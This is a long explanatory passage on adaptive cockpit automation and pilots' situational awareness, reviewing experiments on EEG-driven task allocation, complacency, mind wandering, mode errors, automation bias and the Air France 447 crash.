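In the best-known early loop driven by brain signals, Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995) at NASA used EEG to decide when a person should do a task by hand and when the computer should do it. They wanted to find the best EEG measure of engagement and devised a way to compare the candidates.

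The researchers ran the loop with both negative and positive feedback. With negative feedback, the system automated the task when engagement rose and returned it to the person when engagement fell, so each change countered the last shift in engagement. With positive feedback, it did the reverse. If an index tracks engagement, the loop should be stable under negative feedback and unstable under positive feedback, while an index that is only noise should behave much the same under both. The engagement index from the last section showed this difference most strongly.

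This was a test of the index, and a stable loop does not necessarily help the person using it. Follow-up work did find that people tracked a target more accurately under negative feedback than under positive feedback. The system also had a different aim from the toy example. It gave work back to keep a person involved, whereas most later designs take work away to prevent overload.

The British Cognitive Cockpit, which Taylor and colleagues described in 2003, brought the two traditions together in three modules. The Cognition Monitor estimated the pilot's mental state. The Situation Assessment Support System tracked the mission and recommended actions. The Tasking Interface Manager used output from both to divide tasks between pilot and machine and to decide what the displays should show. Depending on how impaired the pilot was, the system could sound an alert, suggest a correction or temporarily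 take control. Keeping the first two modules separate was sensible, because the right response to a disoriented pilot depends on the situation, such as whether the aircraft is at 30,000 feet or 300 feet.

In the designs so far, control passes back and forth between the pilots and the automation, sometimes on the system's initiative alone. For the European "Third Pilot", Cahill, Callari and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Automation and the Third Pilot*, instead propose a partnership in which the two pilots, the automation and an additional software assistant are "in charge together", with sensors to assess the crew's state and workload. This may avoid the surprise of a sudden takeover. But the FAA's procedures for two human pilots depend on both knowing who is flying at any moment, and a partnership would still need a way to decide who is flying when its members disagree.

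### What is flying now

Adaptive automation has rarely been used outside the laboratory. For a 2024 literature review, Vogl and colleagues searched four databases for a decade of work on adaptive automation in aviation. Of the 133 articles left after screening, most were reviews or design proposals, and only 13 applied adaptive automation.

In July 2026, Hamann and Carstengerdes still knew of no aircraft system that adapted to the pilot's state. Cars already have drowsiness warnings, which usually work by detecting unusual steering. That method would not work well in an airliner in cruise, because the pilots make few control inputs whether or not they are awake.

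Honeywell's pilot state monitoring system may be the closest to a product. *Honeywell and Harmon Eyes Tackle Pilot Sleepiness in the Flight Deck*, published by the aviation news outlet AIN in October 2025, describes a camera that films the pilot's face and software that processes blinking, eye closure, yawning and head posture every 30 seconds. An alarm sounds if the pilot seems drowsy or asleep. Honeywell tested the system in simulators, with tired employees as subjects, and on its own aircraft, including a Boeing 757. An unnamed airline had also been trying it on an Airbus A321 for 18 months. Honeywell put the drowsiness function at technology readiness level 6 of 9, meaning a prototype works in realistic conditions, and expected incapacitation detection to reach that level in 2026. The system could enter service after DARWIN, the European research project behind it, finishes that year.

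Honeywell's system detects sleep, so it doesn't help a pilot who is awake but has too much to do. Its task is easier because closed eyes are a far more direct sign of sleep than any signal in the last section is of overload. Its only response is an alarm, so a mistake does little harm. Sleeping on duty is also common. AIN cites a 2013 study by the British Airline Pilots' Association in which up to 56% of pilots had done so.

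HarmonEyes, another company in the same article, does aim at overload. Its co-founder Adam Gross argues that detecting overload as it happens is too late, so its software uses eye movements to predict when a person will become overloaded. A good prediction would solve the delay problem in the toy example, but AIN doesn't report how often the predictions are right.

### Does it matter when the help comes?

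Taking over a task usually makes the pilot less busy, but a static system could do that without any sensors. To justify the sensors, an experiment has to show that help does more good when it follows the person's state. The strictest comparison uses a "yoked" group, in which each member is paired with someone in the adaptive group and gets the same changes at the same moments. Those changes follow the partner's brain signals, so the two people get identical help and differ only in whether it matches their own state.

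NASA researchers used this design in a later experiment with the 1995 system, which they called the biocybernetic loop. They added a group for whom the task switched between manual and automatic control at random. The adaptive group had lower tracking errors and lower NASA-TLX workload ratings. This is good evidence that the timing of the switches can matter, though it comes from a simple laboratory tracking task. The researchers also recorded brain responses to tones, but none of these measures shows whether people understood what was going on.

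In a more realistic test in 2007, Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell of the US Air Force Research Laboratory trained neural networks on people's physiological signals and used the networks to switch on help during a simulated mission with uninhabited aircraft. Performance improved, and they concluded that such help should take account of what each operator can handle. The improvement in performance doesn't show how the help affected the operators' situational awareness.

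A later project used a more realistic simulation in which operators controlled several drones. Some operators had automation that their physiological signals activated, while others switched the same automation on themselves. Those with the manual switch did slightly better in the first session. Performance with the sensors improved over the next two sessions, so a short experiment might have been misleading. Still, a switch is much cheaper and easier to certify than a cap of electrodes, so sensor-driven systems should have to outperform it.

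#### A flight trainer that adjusts its difficulty

The two most recent experiments are less encouraging. In the first, *Prototyping and Evaluating a Real-time Neuro-Adaptive Virtual Reality Flight Training System* (2025), van Weelden, Prinsen and colleagues tested 15 Dutch air force pilots, most of them near the start of their training, in a virtual-reality simulator. The pilots flew two-minute exercises at five levels of difficulty, from clear skies to heavy fog with a false horizon. After each exercise, a classifier used EEG to label the pilot's workload as high or low. High workload made the next exercise one level easier, and low workload made it one level harder. For comparison, each pilot also flew a fixed sequence from easiest to hardest.

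The two versions did not differ significantly in workload, engagement or flying accuracy. None of the pilots noticed that the adaptive version was responding to them, but ten of the 15 preferred it after the researchers explained it. Some liked not knowing what was coming next, though a random sequence would also have been unpredictable.

This result is weak evidence about whether adaptation can work, because for many pilots the system barely responded to their actual workload. For five of the 15, the classifier gave the same answer on every exercise, whatever the difficulty. The adaptive version began at level 3, so a pilot whose workload was always classified as low would have flown levels 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5, and one whose workload was always classified as high would have flown 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1, regardless of how either pilot was coping.

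One likely reason is that the researchers had trained the classifier on six other pilots doing a different task. Those pilots' high workload came from a memory exercise with sounds, while high workload in the trainer came from poor visibility. The classifier was 78% accurate on the original recordings, but it may have learned to detect listening, or doing two things at once, more than workload in general.

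Even a perfect classifier would have had trouble because the system, like the toy example, had a single limit and no middle category in which to leave the difficulty unchanged. If level 3 overloaded a pilot and level 2 did not, the exercises would alternate between the two throughout the session. The researchers suggest adding a middle category, and recommend comparing the system with a sham version that only appears to adapt, to show whether pilots benefit from the adaptation or from the variety. They did not measure situational awareness.

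#### A checklist assistant that changes its medium

The second experiment, reported in *AdaptiveCoPilot* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), tested an assistant that guides pilots through preflight checks. Eight licensed pilots, only one of whom flew Black Hawks, worked through nine procedures in a virtual Black Hawk cockpit. An fNIRS sensor on the forehead fed three classifiers, one each for working memory, attention and perception. Each used the last ten seconds of signal to classify the pilot as underloaded, optimally loaded or overloaded.

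Microsoft's Phi-3 language model then followed 28 rules to choose how to present the next step. If the pilot was overloaded, it kept to the essentials, mainly a ghostly hand pointing at the right control. If the pilot was underloaded, it added speech, text and background detail. A prompt came whenever ten seconds passed without another correct action, so the pilot's state affected the prompts' form and content but not their timing.

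Every pilot worked in three conditions: with the adaptive guidance, with guidance in a randomly chosen medium, and with only the checklist and an error alarm. This is a better test than most because the random condition shows what guidance achieves without adaptation.

With adaptive guidance, the odds of working memory being at the optimal level were about twice as high as with the checklist alone and four times as high as with random guidance. For perception, both kinds of guidance worked better than the checklist alone, but random guidance worked better than adaptive guidance. Attention did not differ across the three conditions. Wen and colleagues examined the language model's reasoning and found that it repeatedly confused attention with perception and had trouble choosing the right response to either.

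The pilots made about 55% more errors with the adaptive guidance than with the checklist alone, and about as many as with the random guidance. Wen and colleagues suspect that the pilots became complacent and concentrated less because the prompts were comfortable to follow. One pilot complained that after a mistake, the adaptive system gave the next step without making clear which earlier step to go back to.

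Wen and colleagues acknowledge in their results that the differences in completion time were not statistically significant. Their abstract still lists shorter completion times among the benefits, and Causse and colleagues repeat this in their review.

The working memory result also involves some circularity, because the same classifiers controlled the guidance and measured its success. If they were partly responding to something other than working memory load, such as how much the pilot had to read, the system could improve its score without helping the pilot. The odds are also less certain than they look. The classifiers produced ten readings a second from overlapping stretches of signal, so the thousands of readings contain far less independent information than their number suggests. In addition, some of the brain recordings from two of the eight pilots were unusable.

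The pilots' errors, an independent measure, got worse. The experiment shows how a system can move its pilots towards the "optimal" state while they do the job less well. We can't conclude that their awareness fell, since nobody asked them what they understood about the aircraft.

#### An experiment that measured awareness

Parasuraman and colleagues did measure both workload and awareness, and their results are much more positive. They tested 16 young adults, who did not have to be pilots. In five-minute simulated missions, each person identified targets from a drone, guided a ground robot past obstacles, answered radio calls, and watched a map for changes in the position of military units. To help them, software could identify the drone's targets.

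Everyone flew missions in three conditions: with no aid, with an aid that always came on halfway through, and with an aid that came on halfway through only if the person had so far noticed fewer than half of the changes on the map. The trigger was therefore performance, with no body sensors. During the mission, the researchers also asked yes-or-no questions to test perception and comprehension, such as whether there were enemy troops in a particular sector. These are the results for the second half of the missions:

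| Condition | Map changes noticed | Awareness questions answered correctly | Workload rating (1 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 23% | 30% | 43 |
| Aid always on | 43% | 58% | 33 |
| Aid on only after poor performance | 58% | 66% | 24 |

Both kinds of aid lowered workload and improved situational awareness. With the adaptive aid, people had a lower workload and were better at noticing changes than with the aid that always came on, but their situational awareness was not significantly different. Parasuraman and colleagues take this as evidence that help works better when it adapts to the person.

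The problem with that interpretation is that the two conditions were almost the same in practice. Nearly everyone fell below the limit of noticing half the changes, so by the researchers' counts the adaptive aid stayed off in only four of 64 missions. In the other 60, it came on at the same point as the aid that always came on, and did the same job. Even if people had noticed every change in those four missions, the adaptive average would have risen by less than 4 percentage points, while the actual difference was 15. The researchers also found the same pattern after excluding the people whose aid had stayed off. Something other than the adaptation must explain most of the gap, possibly chance or people's expectations.

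The comparison with no aid is more convincing, but its awareness scores also need cautious interpretation. Guessing on yes-or-no questions should give about 50%, yet people without the aid scored 30%. Most likely, they left many questions unanswered and the researchers counted these as wrong. If so, some of the improvement came from having time to answer, and the true gain in understanding could be much smaller than the gain shown in the table.

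People with the aid also noticed about twice as many changes on the map, a measure that did not require asking them questions. Taking work away probably did improve awareness in this experiment. Parasuraman and colleagues had designed the mission so that people could not ignore the task the software had taken over. They still had to check its results and track the drone's position, and at the end they had to use the findings to choose a safe route for a platoon.

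## Why can relieving a pilot of work reduce situational awareness?

When automation takes over a task, the pilot gains some spare attention but loses the main reason for following that task. In the drone experiment described above, people used the spare attention for the rest of the mission, and their awareness probably improved. In other experiments, people with more automation understood less of what was going on and were slow to take over when the automation failed.

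Relieving a pilot of work can reduce situational awareness in at least five ways. People check reliable automation less, they understand less when they watch than when they act, they lose the feel of the controls, their minds wander, and they lose track of what mode the automation is in. Several of these may happen at once, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

### Checking less

Complacency means checking automation less often than its reliability warrants. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence of its effect on performance. Forty people flew a simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any the software missed. For some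 people, the software's success rate stayed constant, either high or low. For others, it alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

After about 20 minutes, people whose software had a constant success rate were substantially worse at catching its failures than people whose software had a varying one. The constant-rate group included people whose software was consistently poor, so a high success rate can't be the whole explanation. People also seem to stop checking when the software's performance never changes.

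In a second experiment, watching for malfunctions was the only task, and people caught them very efficiently however reliable the software was. The malfunctions were therefore easy to see, and people had missed them in the first experiment because steering and managing fuel competed for their attention. This is a problem for adaptive automation, which would take over a task when the pilot is busy with others, since people in the first experiment checked least under those conditions.

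The psychologist Neville Moray objected that missing a failure does not prove complacency. A pilot who looks at a display once a minute will miss about half the warnings that stay visible for 30 seconds. Whether that is too seldom depends on how rare and how dangerous the failures are, and on what else the pilot needs to watch. The 1993 comparison shows that people could catch more failures than the constant-reliability group did, but not how often they should have checked.

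Eye tracking can show where airline pilots stop looking. In *Effects of the Automation Level on Gaze Behavior*, Mercier, Lefrançois and colleagues (2022) had 20 A320 pilots fly approaches to Toulouse in a full-flight simulator. They kept the autopilot off and varied the use of two other aids, the flight director and the autothrust. The flight director puts steering cues on the attitude display, which shows pitch and bank, and the autothrust controls speed.

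With both aids on, the pilots flying rated their workload at 24 out of 100 on the NASA-TLX. Without autothrust the rating was 44, and with neither aid it was 86, though judging by the statistics, these comparisons seem to have used ratings from only nine pilots. With both aids, the pilots flying spent less time looking at the speed and engine instruments than when they controlled the thrust themselves. They also looked longer at the attitude display, and less at the instruments showing deviation from the path, than when they had neither aid.

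Mercier and colleagues call this shift a logical consequence of delegating the work, and it may be sensible. But they worry that pilots come to use the guidance as their reference instead of the speed and path it is supposed to control. If the guidance were wrong, such a pilot could follow it perfectly and be slow to notice the error.

The gaze of the pilots monitoring stayed much the same in all three conditions, which suggests that the second pilot can make up for some of the loss. But Jarvis, in *Concurrent pilot instrument monitoring in the automated multi-crew airline cockpit*, found that both pilots looked less at the attitude display when crews turned on the autopilot. The flying pilot's time on it fell from an average of 213 seconds to 48, and the monitoring pilot's fell from 59 to 40. Both spent more time looking at the navigation display. Jarvis concluded that the monitoring pilot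 had copied the flying pilot's shift in attention instead of covering for it, which would mean that the two were not checking the instruments independently.

### Watching instead of acting

A pilot who is looking at the right display can still understand less than one who is doing the task. For example, suppose a pilot is planning an airliner's descent from 39,000 feet to cross a certain point at 16,000 feet. The aircraft must lose 23,000 feet, which takes 11.5 minutes at 2,000 feet a minute. At 300 knots, or five nautical miles a minute, it covers 57.5 miles in that time, so the descent has to start about 58 miles before the point.

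A pilot who has worked this out also knows that the aircraft should be at about 27,500 feet when it is 29 miles away, and will notice if it is 3,000 feet too high. If the flight management system does the calculation instead, the aircraft will follow the same path, but the pilot may have no expected altitude to check it against.

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the effect of this change in 1995. People chose routes in a navigation task while an expert system did none, some or all of the deciding. The system then failed, and they had to decide alone. Those who had relied on full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked manually, and they had understood less of the situation before the failure. This loss of understanding was smaller for people who had made part of the decision themselves.

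People with full automation still perceived the basic facts, but they understood them less well. Their workload ratings did not fall with their awareness, so having too little to do is not an obvious explanation. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, in which people saw the information but did not have to use it. However, the task was much simpler than flying an airliner, and the participants did not have years of experience in it.

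Two studies by Stephen Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, suggest that relieving pilots of work can make them less aware of their surroundings. In the first, from 2005, pilots flying by visual landmarks with a satellite navigation display were less aware of where they were, although the display showed their position all the time. In the second, a year later, even perfunctory conversation about where they were and where they were going reversed the effect. The conversation made them use the information already on the screen, without adding any.

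Giving the pilot back a small task might help if passivity is part of the problem. Yiu, Li and colleagues tested this at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University in *Enhancing pilot-autopilot collaboration in cruising operations through task allocation* (2025). Twenty-four cadet pilots each flew three cruise flights in an A320 simulator: one fully automated, one with the autothrust disengaged, and one by hand. The cadets reacted significantly faster with the autothrust disengaged than in the fully automated flight. Their EEG suggested that they were also more alert and less drowsy, and their workload did not rise significantly.

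That result is promising because it came from controlling only the thrust. *How do the levels of automation in flight operations affect pilots* (Yiu, Ng and colleagues, 2024), an earlier experiment with 12 cadets, also found that reactions were fastest in partly automated flight and that flying fully by hand significantly raised workload.

But neither experiment establishes that the cadets understood more about the flight. The 2025 paper describes the change in EEG as a rise in "awareness", but brain signals of this kind are better evidence of alertness than of whether a pilot's beliefs match the facts. Fast reactions don't prove understanding either, because a pilot can respond quickly to a signal and misjudge what it means. A rise in workload too small to be statistically significant with 24 people could also matter over a long night flight.

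### Losing the feel of the aircraft

A pilot flying by hand learns about the aircraft through the controls as well as the instruments. Suppose an engine on the right wing slowly loses power, so the aircraft tends to turn right. The pilot has to hold more and more pressure against the turn, and will probably wonder why. An autopilot can make the same correction without the pilot feeling anything. If it reaches the limit of what it can correct and disconnects, the pilot suddenly has to control an aircraft that is already badly out of balance.

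Laboratory experiments around 1980 supported the idea that people get useful information through their hands. Christopher Wickens and Colin Kessel had some people steer a moving symbol on a screen while others watched an autopilot do it. They then changed how the system responded to its controls. The people steering noticed the change faster, probably in part because they could feel that their movements no longer had the usual effect.

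It is less clear how much of this applies to a modern airliner. On an Airbus, the pilot's sidestick sends electrical signals to computers, so it conveys little about the forces on the aircraft even in manual flight. The thrust levers also stay still while the autothrust changes the engine power, whereas on most Boeing airliners they move. Designers can add such feedback to automated flight, but pilots would still have to notice it and work out the cause.

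### Mind wandering

Perhaps the most obvious worry is that a pilot with less to do will start thinking about something else. In *Thoughts in Flight*, Casner and Schooler (2014) asked 18 Boeing 747-400 pilots what they were thinking about during a simulated arrival into New York. Every two minutes, the pilots said whether their thoughts were about the immediate task, the flight more broadly (such as planning ahead), or something unrelated. Each pilot answered eight times, giving 144 answers.

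The pilots chose how much automation to use. At the lower level, they decided when to descend and selected the altitudes and speeds. At the higher level, the flight management system did most of this. The table also compares the answers by whether the pilots were meeting their altitude and speed targets and whether either pilot was operating the automation's controls at the time.

| Situation | Answers | Immediate task | Flight more broadly | Unrelated |
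|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower automation | 24 | 50% | 29% | 21% |
| Higher automation | 120 | 27% | 56% | 18% |
| Missing a target | 28 | 50% | 43% | 7% |
| Meeting the targets | 116 | 26% | 53% | 21% |
| Operating the automation | 43 | 47% | 51% | 2% |
| Not operating it | 101 | 24% | 52% | 25% |

The results in the first two rows favor automation. Pilots who used more of it thought less about the immediate task and more about the rest of the flight, and they were no more likely to think about something unrelated. Their minds wandered when the flight was going well and when nobody needed to touch the controls. A system that works well could therefore cause mind wandering even at a modest level of automation.

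One limitation is that the pilots chose their own level of automation, and those who chose the lower level may have done so because the arrival was already getting difficult. Only 24 answers came from that level, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference in unrelated thoughts. Casner and Schooler also avoided testing awareness, since that might have revealed the purpose of the study. The results therefore don't show that the pilots who thought ahead were better informed, or that those who daydreamed missed anything.

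A wandering mind is not always dangerous. Casner and Schooler cite evidence that short mental breaks can improve sustained attention, and the pilots they studied seem to have chosen sensible moments to take them. But a pilot has to check the aircraft to know that the moment is still a good one. Unrelated thoughts may be more common on a real flight than in the study, because the pilots in the study had a fairly demanding arrival to fly and knew that researchers were watching.

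A later study by the same two researchers found more direct evidence of harm. According to UC Santa Barbara, where Schooler works, pilots monitoring a simulated flight reported unrelated thoughts up to half the time, and these often led them to miss events. Other tasks, such as talking to air traffic control, kept the pilots from tiring but also made them miss things. Overall, they missed about a quarter of what they were supposed to catch. Giving pilots more to do may therefore replace mind-wandering with another distraction.

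### Losing track of the mode

An autopilot has many modes, which determine what it is meant to achieve and how it responds to a setting. A pilot who is mistaken about which mode is on may understand the weather, route and fuel and still be wrong about what the aircraft will do next.

In January 1992, an Airbus A320 crashed into a mountain while approaching Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. One knob set either the angle or the rate of descent, depending on the mode. SA Technologies, Endsley's consulting firm, lists the crash as a possible mode error in which the crew meant to select a descent of 3.3 degrees but selected 3,300 feet a minute, though nobody could establish this for certain. At a typical approach speed, 3.3 degrees is about 850 feet a minute, so the error would have made the aircraft descend roughly four times as fast as intended.

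Mode confusion can happen even when a pilot is alert and working hard on the automation, and the pilot may then work even harder to find out why the aircraft isn't doing what they expected. In *Thoughts in Flight*, half the answers from pilots who were missing their targets were about the immediate task, and Casner and Schooler suggest that struggles with the automation had taken their attention away from the wider flight. Adaptive automation could add to the problem because the pilot would also have to keep track of changes the system made by itself.

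### The case of Air France 447

The crash of Air France flight 447 is probably the best-known example of a crew that suddenly had to take over from automation. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, over the Atlantic at night, at 35,000 feet. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report in 2012, after recovering the flight recorders from the ocean floor.

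Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the readings became inconsistent. The autopilot and autothrust disconnected within seconds. The flight controls also changed to a mode that no longer protected the aircraft from stalling, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to provide enough lift.

The crew could have kept the aircraft safe by holding roughly the pitch and thrust it already had. Instead, the pilot flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to almost 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither co-pilot mentioned a stall. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected but did not work out the problem either. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board.

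The ice had disrupted the airspeed readings for only about a minute. The BEA concluded that the crew probably never understood that the initial problem was only a loss of airspeed information. In terms of Endsley's levels, some of the important facts were available and even audible, but the crew did not combine them into a correct understanding of what the aircraft was doing.

*Does effective gaze behavior lead to enhanced performance* cites this accident and the crash of Colgan Air flight 3407, also in 2009, as examples of ineffective monitoring. Poor monitoring was part of what went wrong after the disconnection. But in the minutes before it, the co-pilots had been discussing the weather ahead and had turned slightly to avoid some of it, so the evidence doesn't support the simple explanation that having less work had made the crew stop paying attention.

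The BEA also identified causes that had little to do with how much work the autopilot had been doing. The crew had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. The autopilot's disconnection startled them. The flight director's cues disappeared and returned, and may have encouraged the pilot to keep the nose up. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed became very low, so lowering the nose, which was the correct response, could set it off again. The monitoring pilot could not easily see the other pilot's sidestick inputs, and could not feel them because the two sticks were not linked. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions and kept control.

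The accident does show that automation can return control to pilots under the worst conditions. The autopilot disconnected because it no longer had reliable data, and the pilots suddenly had to fly with the same poor data in an aircraft that now handled differently. Unreliable data might also limit an adaptive system. Even if sensors had detected that the crew was overloaded, the system could not safely have handed control back to an autopilot that still lacked a reliable airspeed.

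But this autopilot was static, and it disconnected because of faulty inputs, not because of the pilots' mental state. A single accident also has no comparison group. We therefore can't tell from Air France 447 whether adaptive automation would make such accidents more or less common, or whether these pilots would have coped better if they had been flying by hand before the autopilot disconnected.

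### Does more automation usually mean less awareness?

In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. They divided the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They counted automation as greater if it covered later stages or did more of the work within a stage.

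The researchers predicted a "lumberjack effect", named for the idea that taller trees have farther to fall. They expected more automation to improve performance and reduce workload while it works, but to leave people less aware of the situation and worse at taking over when it fails.

To combine such different experiments, they used Kendall's tau, a measure of whether two rankings go together. A value of 1 means that the outcome rose whenever automation increased, −1 means that it fell whenever automation increased, and 0 means no trend. These are the averages:

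| Outcome | Average tau |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | −0.34 |
| Workload | −0.24 |
| Situational awareness | −0.29 |

All four averages went in the predicted direction, and the evidence was strongest for better routine performance. The drop in awareness was only just statistically significant, and the drop in workload did not reach the researchers' threshold for significance. In these experiments, the evidence that more automation reduced workload was therefore weaker than the evidence that it reduced awareness.

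Of the 11 experiments that measured awareness, five tended to show it falling with more automation, two showed it rising and four showed no trend. The negative effects seemed most likely when the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. That fits the account of passive processing, because a person who still has to choose the action has a reason to understand the analysis.

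Kendall's tau reflects the order of the results but not their size, so the averages don't show how much awareness a pilot would lose. The researchers also accepted indirect signs of awareness, such as failing to notice an automation error. This is reasonable when no better measure exists, but it makes a fall in awareness harder to distinguish from a fall in performance.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, challenged the idea that these results apply to experts doing complicated work. They tested expert operators in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant, which reproduces the whole plant rather than a single task, and did not find the predicted trade-offs.

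The disagreement is partly about what simple experiments can predict. In a response to another researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones, with behaviour that emerges from the interaction of many parts. They therefore think that adding up results from simple tasks will not show what happens in a control room or a cockpit, and that it is better to study the complex setting itself and derive design principles from that. Experts may also have ways of following an automated process that a student with an hour's training lacks.

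Three members of the team behind the meta-analysis helped write the reply, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues accept that the degree of automation had no clear effect in the power plant experiment, but deny that it was a fair test. They object to Jamieson and Skraaning's choice of automation, their method of assessing awareness, and the lack of a measure of routine performance. They also think the experiment may have had too few participants to detect an effect, and point out that some of the operators' own ratings fitted the predicted pattern.

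The reply is a good reason not to treat the power plant result as proof that experts are immune. If an experiment can't detect a modest loss of awareness, finding no loss is weak evidence that there was none. But the objection about complexity still holds, because criticising one realistic experiment does not turn 18 mostly simpler ones into evidence about airline pilots. The most defensible conclusion is that more automation can reduce awareness, and did so in several experiments, but that the average can't be used to predict the size of the loss in a particular cockpit.

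### When relief restores awareness

Too much work can also reduce awareness. For *Investigating the role of flight phase and task difficulty*, Ayala and colleagues asked 18 pilots with little flying experience to land in a desktop simulator, with either no wind or high winds. In high winds, the pilots looked at the runway for longer, moved their gaze around less, and monitored the instruments less. Focusing on the runway is reasonable when landing in a strong wind, but a pilot who looks only outside may not notice that the airspeed is dropping.

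Something similar may have happened to the A320 pilots in Mercier and colleagues' experiment, who did not get better at keeping track of everything when they had to do more of the flying themselves. When they lost the autothrust but kept the flight director, they looked at their speed more. When they also lost the flight director, they spent more time looking at the path instruments and less looking at their speed, even though they were still controlling it themselves. In that condition, five of the 20 pilots had to abandon the landing because the approach was not stable.

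In such cases, automating a task can give a pilot enough capacity to perceive and think about the rest of the flight. The two experiments in the meta-analysis where awareness tended to rise with automation show that this is possible. In one of them, reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber found lower workload and higher awareness when the automation chose between the options in a control task.

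That finding seems to conflict with Endsley and Kiris's result four years earlier, in which automating a decision reduced comprehension. Both can be true if the effect depends on what else the person needs to do. Automating one decision may free attention for other things when there are many to keep track of, but if that decision is nearly the whole task, the person has little reason left to think about the situation.

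Situational awareness also depends on what people do with the attention they save. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of research on drivers, concludes that automation worsens awareness when drivers use their freedom to do something unrelated to driving. Adaptive cruise control manages only the speed, so the driver still has to watch the road, whereas a highly automated car lets the driver look away altogether. Similarly, a pilot who no longer has to calculate the fuel might look at the weather or at something unrelated to the flight.

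### Why a workload target does not protect awareness

An adaptive system usually aims to keep the pilot's workload within a certain range, but a pilot within that range may have stopped supervising.

This could go wrong with the hypothetical system from the last section, which has limits of 70 and 40. Suppose it has taken over the fuel calculations from two pilots approaching the storms, and both pilots' workload scores have dropped from 75 to 50.

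The first pilot keeps checking the calculations, which adds 10 points and brings the total to 60. The second ignores them and stays at 50. Both scores are within the range, so the system does nothing. Radio traffic then increases, which adds 15 points to each score. The first pilot is now at 75, so the system takes over another task. The second is at 65 and keeps the rest of the work.

The system has taken more work away from the pilot who was supervising it properly. If that pilot also checks the second automated task, the score may rise above the limit again. The easiest way for a pilot to stay comfortable and keep the remaining tasks is to stop checking the automation. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the system treats the effort of supervision as part of the load it should reduce.

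A quiet flight can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose the flight takes up only 20 points of a pilot's capacity, low enough for the system to return a task and keep the pilot involved. But the pilot is also planning a house move, which takes up another 30 points. If the sensors respond to mental effort in general, they will measure 50 points and the system will not return the task. Some brain signals do change when the mind wanders, as the section on sensors explained, but they also change for other reasons.

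Better sensors would not remove the basic problem, because even a perfectly accurate workload score measures how much of the pilot's capacity is in use, not what it is used for. The control loop also makes the score less informative. A good thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees in both mild and freezing weather, so the room's temperature is a poor guide to the weather outside. Similarly, a good adaptive system would keep the pilot's workload score near 50 whether it had taken over one task or five, so the score would not show how much of the flight the pilot was still handling.

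Automation can respond to vigilance, or how well a person is sustaining attention, instead of workload. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* describes a system that estimates a controller's vigilance. While vigilance is adequate, the software does much of the work, including resolving some conflicts between aircraft by itself. When vigilance falls, the controller has to do more by hand, and the software highlights aircraft the controller has not looked at for some time. This at least treats a disengaged person differently from one who is comfortable and attentive.

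But a pilot can be alert without understanding what the aircraft is doing. The crew of Air France 447 were surely wide awake as they fell towards the sea, but they did not know the aircraft had stalled. An alertness monitor might have detected nothing wrong, and a workload monitor would have detected overload, but neither would have detected that the crew had misunderstood the situation.

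## What happens to a pilot's judgement when software recommends a decision?

A bad recommendation should be easier to stop than a bad autopilot command, because nothing happens until the pilot agrees to it, whereas an autopilot acts first and the pilot has to notice the error. But pilots can check a recommendation only against their own understanding of the situation, and building that understanding is much of the work that the recommendation saves.

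In the experiments in the last section, increasing automation seemed most likely to reduce awareness when it went from analysing information to choosing an action. Software that recommends a decision also chooses an action, although the pilot remains formally in charge. If it names a suitable airport, the pilot can agree and divert there without working out how much fuel will be left on landing.

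A pilot who compares every airport in range before accepting the software's top recommendation has done the whole task by hand and read the list as well. Advice saves the most time when the pilot checks it least, so a faster decision doesn't necessarily mean the advice is helping.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is relying on a system's advice, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking the evidence oneself. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) studied it in pilots of aircraft with electronic displays and divided the resulting errors into two kinds. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, such as diverting to a recommended airport even though a notice on another screen shows that its runway is closed. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For instance, a pilot who relies on a fuel warning may not notice a leak too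 slow to trigger it.

Omission errors overlap with complacency, but complacency is about how often a pilot checks, while automation bias is about what the pilot accepts instead of checking.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes an experiment in which Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students fly a basic simulator, half of them with an automated aid. When the aid failed, its users responded far less often than people who had only the instruments. *Automation*, a report on a comparison of this kind, concludes that having the aid caused these omission errors. But the aid modestly improved performance when it was working.

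Whether a decision aid helps on average depends on how often it fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people respond correctly 90% of the time without an aid, 95% when the aid works, and 60% when it fails. The aid improves the average as long as it fails less than one time in seven. It might still reduce safety in an aircraft if it tends to fail in the rare situations where a mistake is most dangerous.

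Mosier and colleagues also made some pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may already have been more careful. When the pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they tended to "remember" seeing evidence that had not been there. A pilot's own account is therefore weak evidence that they checked the advice before following it.

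### The storm diversion, worked twice

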